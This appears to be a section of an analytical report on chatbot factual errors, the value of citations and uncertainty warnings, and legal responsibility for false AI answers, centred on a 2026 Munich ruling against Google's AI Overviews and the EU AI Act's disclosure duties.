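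The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the audit lists several kinds of sourcing error, including invented links, sources that readers cannot easily reach, false statements about whether a source is available, and crediting the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. It also lists an overconfident tone as a separate fault.

The journalists were well qualified to judge answers about the news. But their employers compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work, so the journalists had some reason to mark harshly. The results are more than a year old, and developers have replaced the models since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the results in July 2026. By then 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots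 for news, compared with 7% of online news consumers at the time of the audit.

More recent audits suggest that the errors have become subtler. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that can lend credibility to conspiracy theories. Full Fact's daily tests also found outdated or misapplied rules more often than outright falsehoods. Readers can check a quotation or a date by opening a link, but they can confirm every sentence in an answer without learning that it omitted the main objection.

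#### Whether people open the links

Most people probably don't check cited sources. In Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even if that quarter opened every link and noticed half of the unsupported claims, seven in eight users would miss any given unsupported claim. The true share is probably higher, since few people open every link and the survey relied on self-reports.

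Click data also suggest that many people read Google's AI summary instead of the pages in the search results. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* cites research on 300,000 search terms, in which clicks on the top-ranking pages were 34.5% lower when an AI Overview appeared. The research counted clicks on ordinary search results, not on the overview's own links. Some people may also have needed only a simple fact that the summary gave correctly.

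Links can influence readers who never open them. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on the news brands the answers cited. If a chatbot misreads an article from a respected newspaper and cites it, readers may therefore be more likely to believe the mistake.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) is more favourable to citations. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations made participants rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. One possible reason is that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation only makes it feel complete. These findings may both be true, because a link can reassure people who don't open it and help those who do to spot errors. A more direct test would give people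 a false sentence with a link to a respected page that does not support it, and record who opened the page and who changed their mind.

### Warnings attached to the doubtful sentence

A more specific warning marks the part of an answer that may be wrong. Software can highlight words to which the model gave a low probability. Alternatively, a different program can split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each, and flag any that it cannot support.

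The best evidence that specific warnings work comes from Spearing and colleagues' second experiment. After the article, some participants read a 77-word note stating that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and describing the main criticisms of the theory. The note significantly reduced the article's influence, with an effect size of 0.36 (the difference between groups, in standard deviations). The general passage about AI had a non-significant effect size of 0.25, and the two effects did not differ significantly. Participants who received both the passage and the note were statistically indistinguishable from people who had never read the misleading article.

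That note depended on somebody knowing the article was wrong. A chatbot usually cannot attach a correction to its own error, because if it had recognized the error, it could have left the error out. Its developer has to rely on weaker signs that an answer may be wrong.

Highlighting based on those signs has had mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues describe an online trial by Bo and colleagues, in which 400 people received a language model's advice while solving logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test and estimating numbers from images. The researchers compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But the interventions generally did not help people rely on the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and some participants became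 more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on it.

Law-school puzzles are a hard test for highlighting possible errors, because participants can't look up a step in the reasoning that they doubt. Highlighting might work better for dates or doses, which users can look up. But highlighting based on the model's own probabilities would miss a falsehood the model had learned as fact, such as an outdated tax threshold. It can then make the error more convincing by drawing attention to harmless words and making the false figure look as if it had been checked.

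Blanchard and colleagues also mention that people's behaviour changed when a system stated that it had no source data for its answer. Such a statement is simpler to understand than coloured text, but they think companies are unlikely to provide one voluntarily.

#### The cost of false alarms

A second check can catch errors that the first model made with high confidence, but it also flags some true sentences. For example, a checker might flag 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones.

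| Invented figures, per 1,000 sentences | False sentences flagged | True sentences flagged | Share of flags that are right | False sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 are false | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 25 are false | 20 | About 98 | 17% | 5 |

In the first row, most flags are false alarms even though the checker catches most errors, because true sentences far outnumber false ones. If the chatbot improves but the checker doesn't, each flag becomes less reliable, and users who keep finding that flagged sentences are true will learn to ignore the colour. To keep the flags useful, the developer has to reduce false alarms as the chatbot improves. If the checker in the first row flagged only 2% of true sentences, 68% of its flags would be right.

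False alarms burden a novice more than an expert. A pharmacist can see at a glance that a flagged dose is correct, but a parent has to look it up or ring somebody. At two minutes each, the 95 false alarms would take more than three hours to check. A frightened patient might stop taking the medicine.

In the first row, about 1.2% of unflagged sentences are false, compared with 5% of all sentences, so a user is right to trust them more. But presenting them as verified would overstate what the checker did and make the ten errors it missed more convincing.

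### The Munich ruling

If warnings and links don't protect most readers, someone other than the reader may have to take responsibility for the errors. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I) held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews.

Two related publishing companies had brought the case. In January 2026, a search for one company's name with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began by confirming the suspicion. It described subscription traps, frequent name changes and ties to disreputable firms. The first source it cited, a law firm's article about another business, did not mention the publishers. The overview had apparently merged separate companies, and readers would see no sign of this unless they opened the link.

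The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publishers used its online form. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced similar text. Google later asked for more information, and the overviews eventually changed.

German courts had previously treated search engines as intermediaries, which generally had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich court gave several reasons for treating an overview differently:

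- Google's system wrote the answer in its own words, with its own structure and recommendations.
- The overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who ran those websites.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites over statements that the websites had never made.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court rejected this defence and compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects the impression. The overview made complete sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

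The court noted that there was no prominent warning, so a company might add one. The ruling does not settle whether that would help, but a warning alone might not be enough, because the court's main point was that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it.

The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected part of the publishers' application, including a claim about working with a debt collector. The order is an interim injunction and required no proof that Google was at fault. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained.

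Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal. Google said that the vast majority of its overviews were accurate. It also repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). In September 2025, according to PPC Land, another German court, in Frankfurt, had dismissed a complaint about an overview because the text was not false, but agreed in principle that a false overview could be unlawful.

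The Munich ruling protects the people and companies that an answer describes, but it does not directly help a reader who acts on a false answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case closer to that situation, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues report that the tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. But an airline's chatbot explains the airline's own rules. Neither case settles what a developer owes someone who asks a general chatbot about a medicine.

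### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to make AI-generated content identifiable. It also requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026), this disclosure rule does not ban newsrooms from using AI and began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect on the same date.

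These duties address mistakes about who or what produced a text. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a rash already knows that an AI will answer. The duties do not require a chatbot to state how often it is wrong or to mark doubtful sentences.

Knowing that a text came from an AI may not protect users much. In both of Spearing and colleagues' experiments, a misleading article influenced readers about as much under ChatGPT's name as under a human author's. In Cheng and colleagues' study, an AI label did not weaken the effect of flattering advice. Labels may still matter for other reasons, such as preventing a lonely person from believing a chatbot is human.

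The Act also gives a misled reader little direct help. According to PPC Land, the Munich court concluded that the Act offered only a way to complain to the authorities that supervise the market. The publishers won under ordinary German civil law.

### Who should carry the burden

Critics of notices argue that they shift the work of finding errors from the company to the people least able to do it. Each of the five steps is harder for someone who reads poorly, is frightened, or does not know that an official source exists. A developer can test thousands of answers against their sources, while a user sees one answer and may not know what a good source looks like.

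Relying on users also wastes effort when many people see the same error. If 10,000 people read the same false overview and each spent five minutes checking it, they would spend more than 800 hours on work the company could do once. This argument is weaker for private conversations, because each answer may be new and no company can have staff read them all. The company would have to rely on automatic checks, which raise false alarms and miss some errors.

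Companies also influence how much people trust their products. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation may warn users about its chatbot while advertising it as reliable. Regulators can act against such advertising. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

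Defenders of warning notices reply that users have a right to know what they are using, and that adults should be free to accept a risk. Someone who cannot afford a solicitor may reasonably prefer an answer that is right nine times out of ten to no answer. If companies were liable for every mistake, they might decline to answer questions about law and medicine, and the people with the fewest alternatives would lose most. Google made a version of this argument to a court in Munich, which found that the company had not shown that liability would make AI search impossible.

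The reply that users can accept the risk supports publishing error rates and sources, but it doesn't justify letting a notice excuse a false answer. People can't accept a risk without some idea of its size, and "can make mistakes" fits both a chatbot that is wrong once in ten answers and one that is wrong once in ten thousand. The reply also assumes that the person who takes the risk bears it, but the harm can fall on people who never chose it, such as the Munich publishers whom the overview accused of fraud, or a child whose parent reads a wrong dose.
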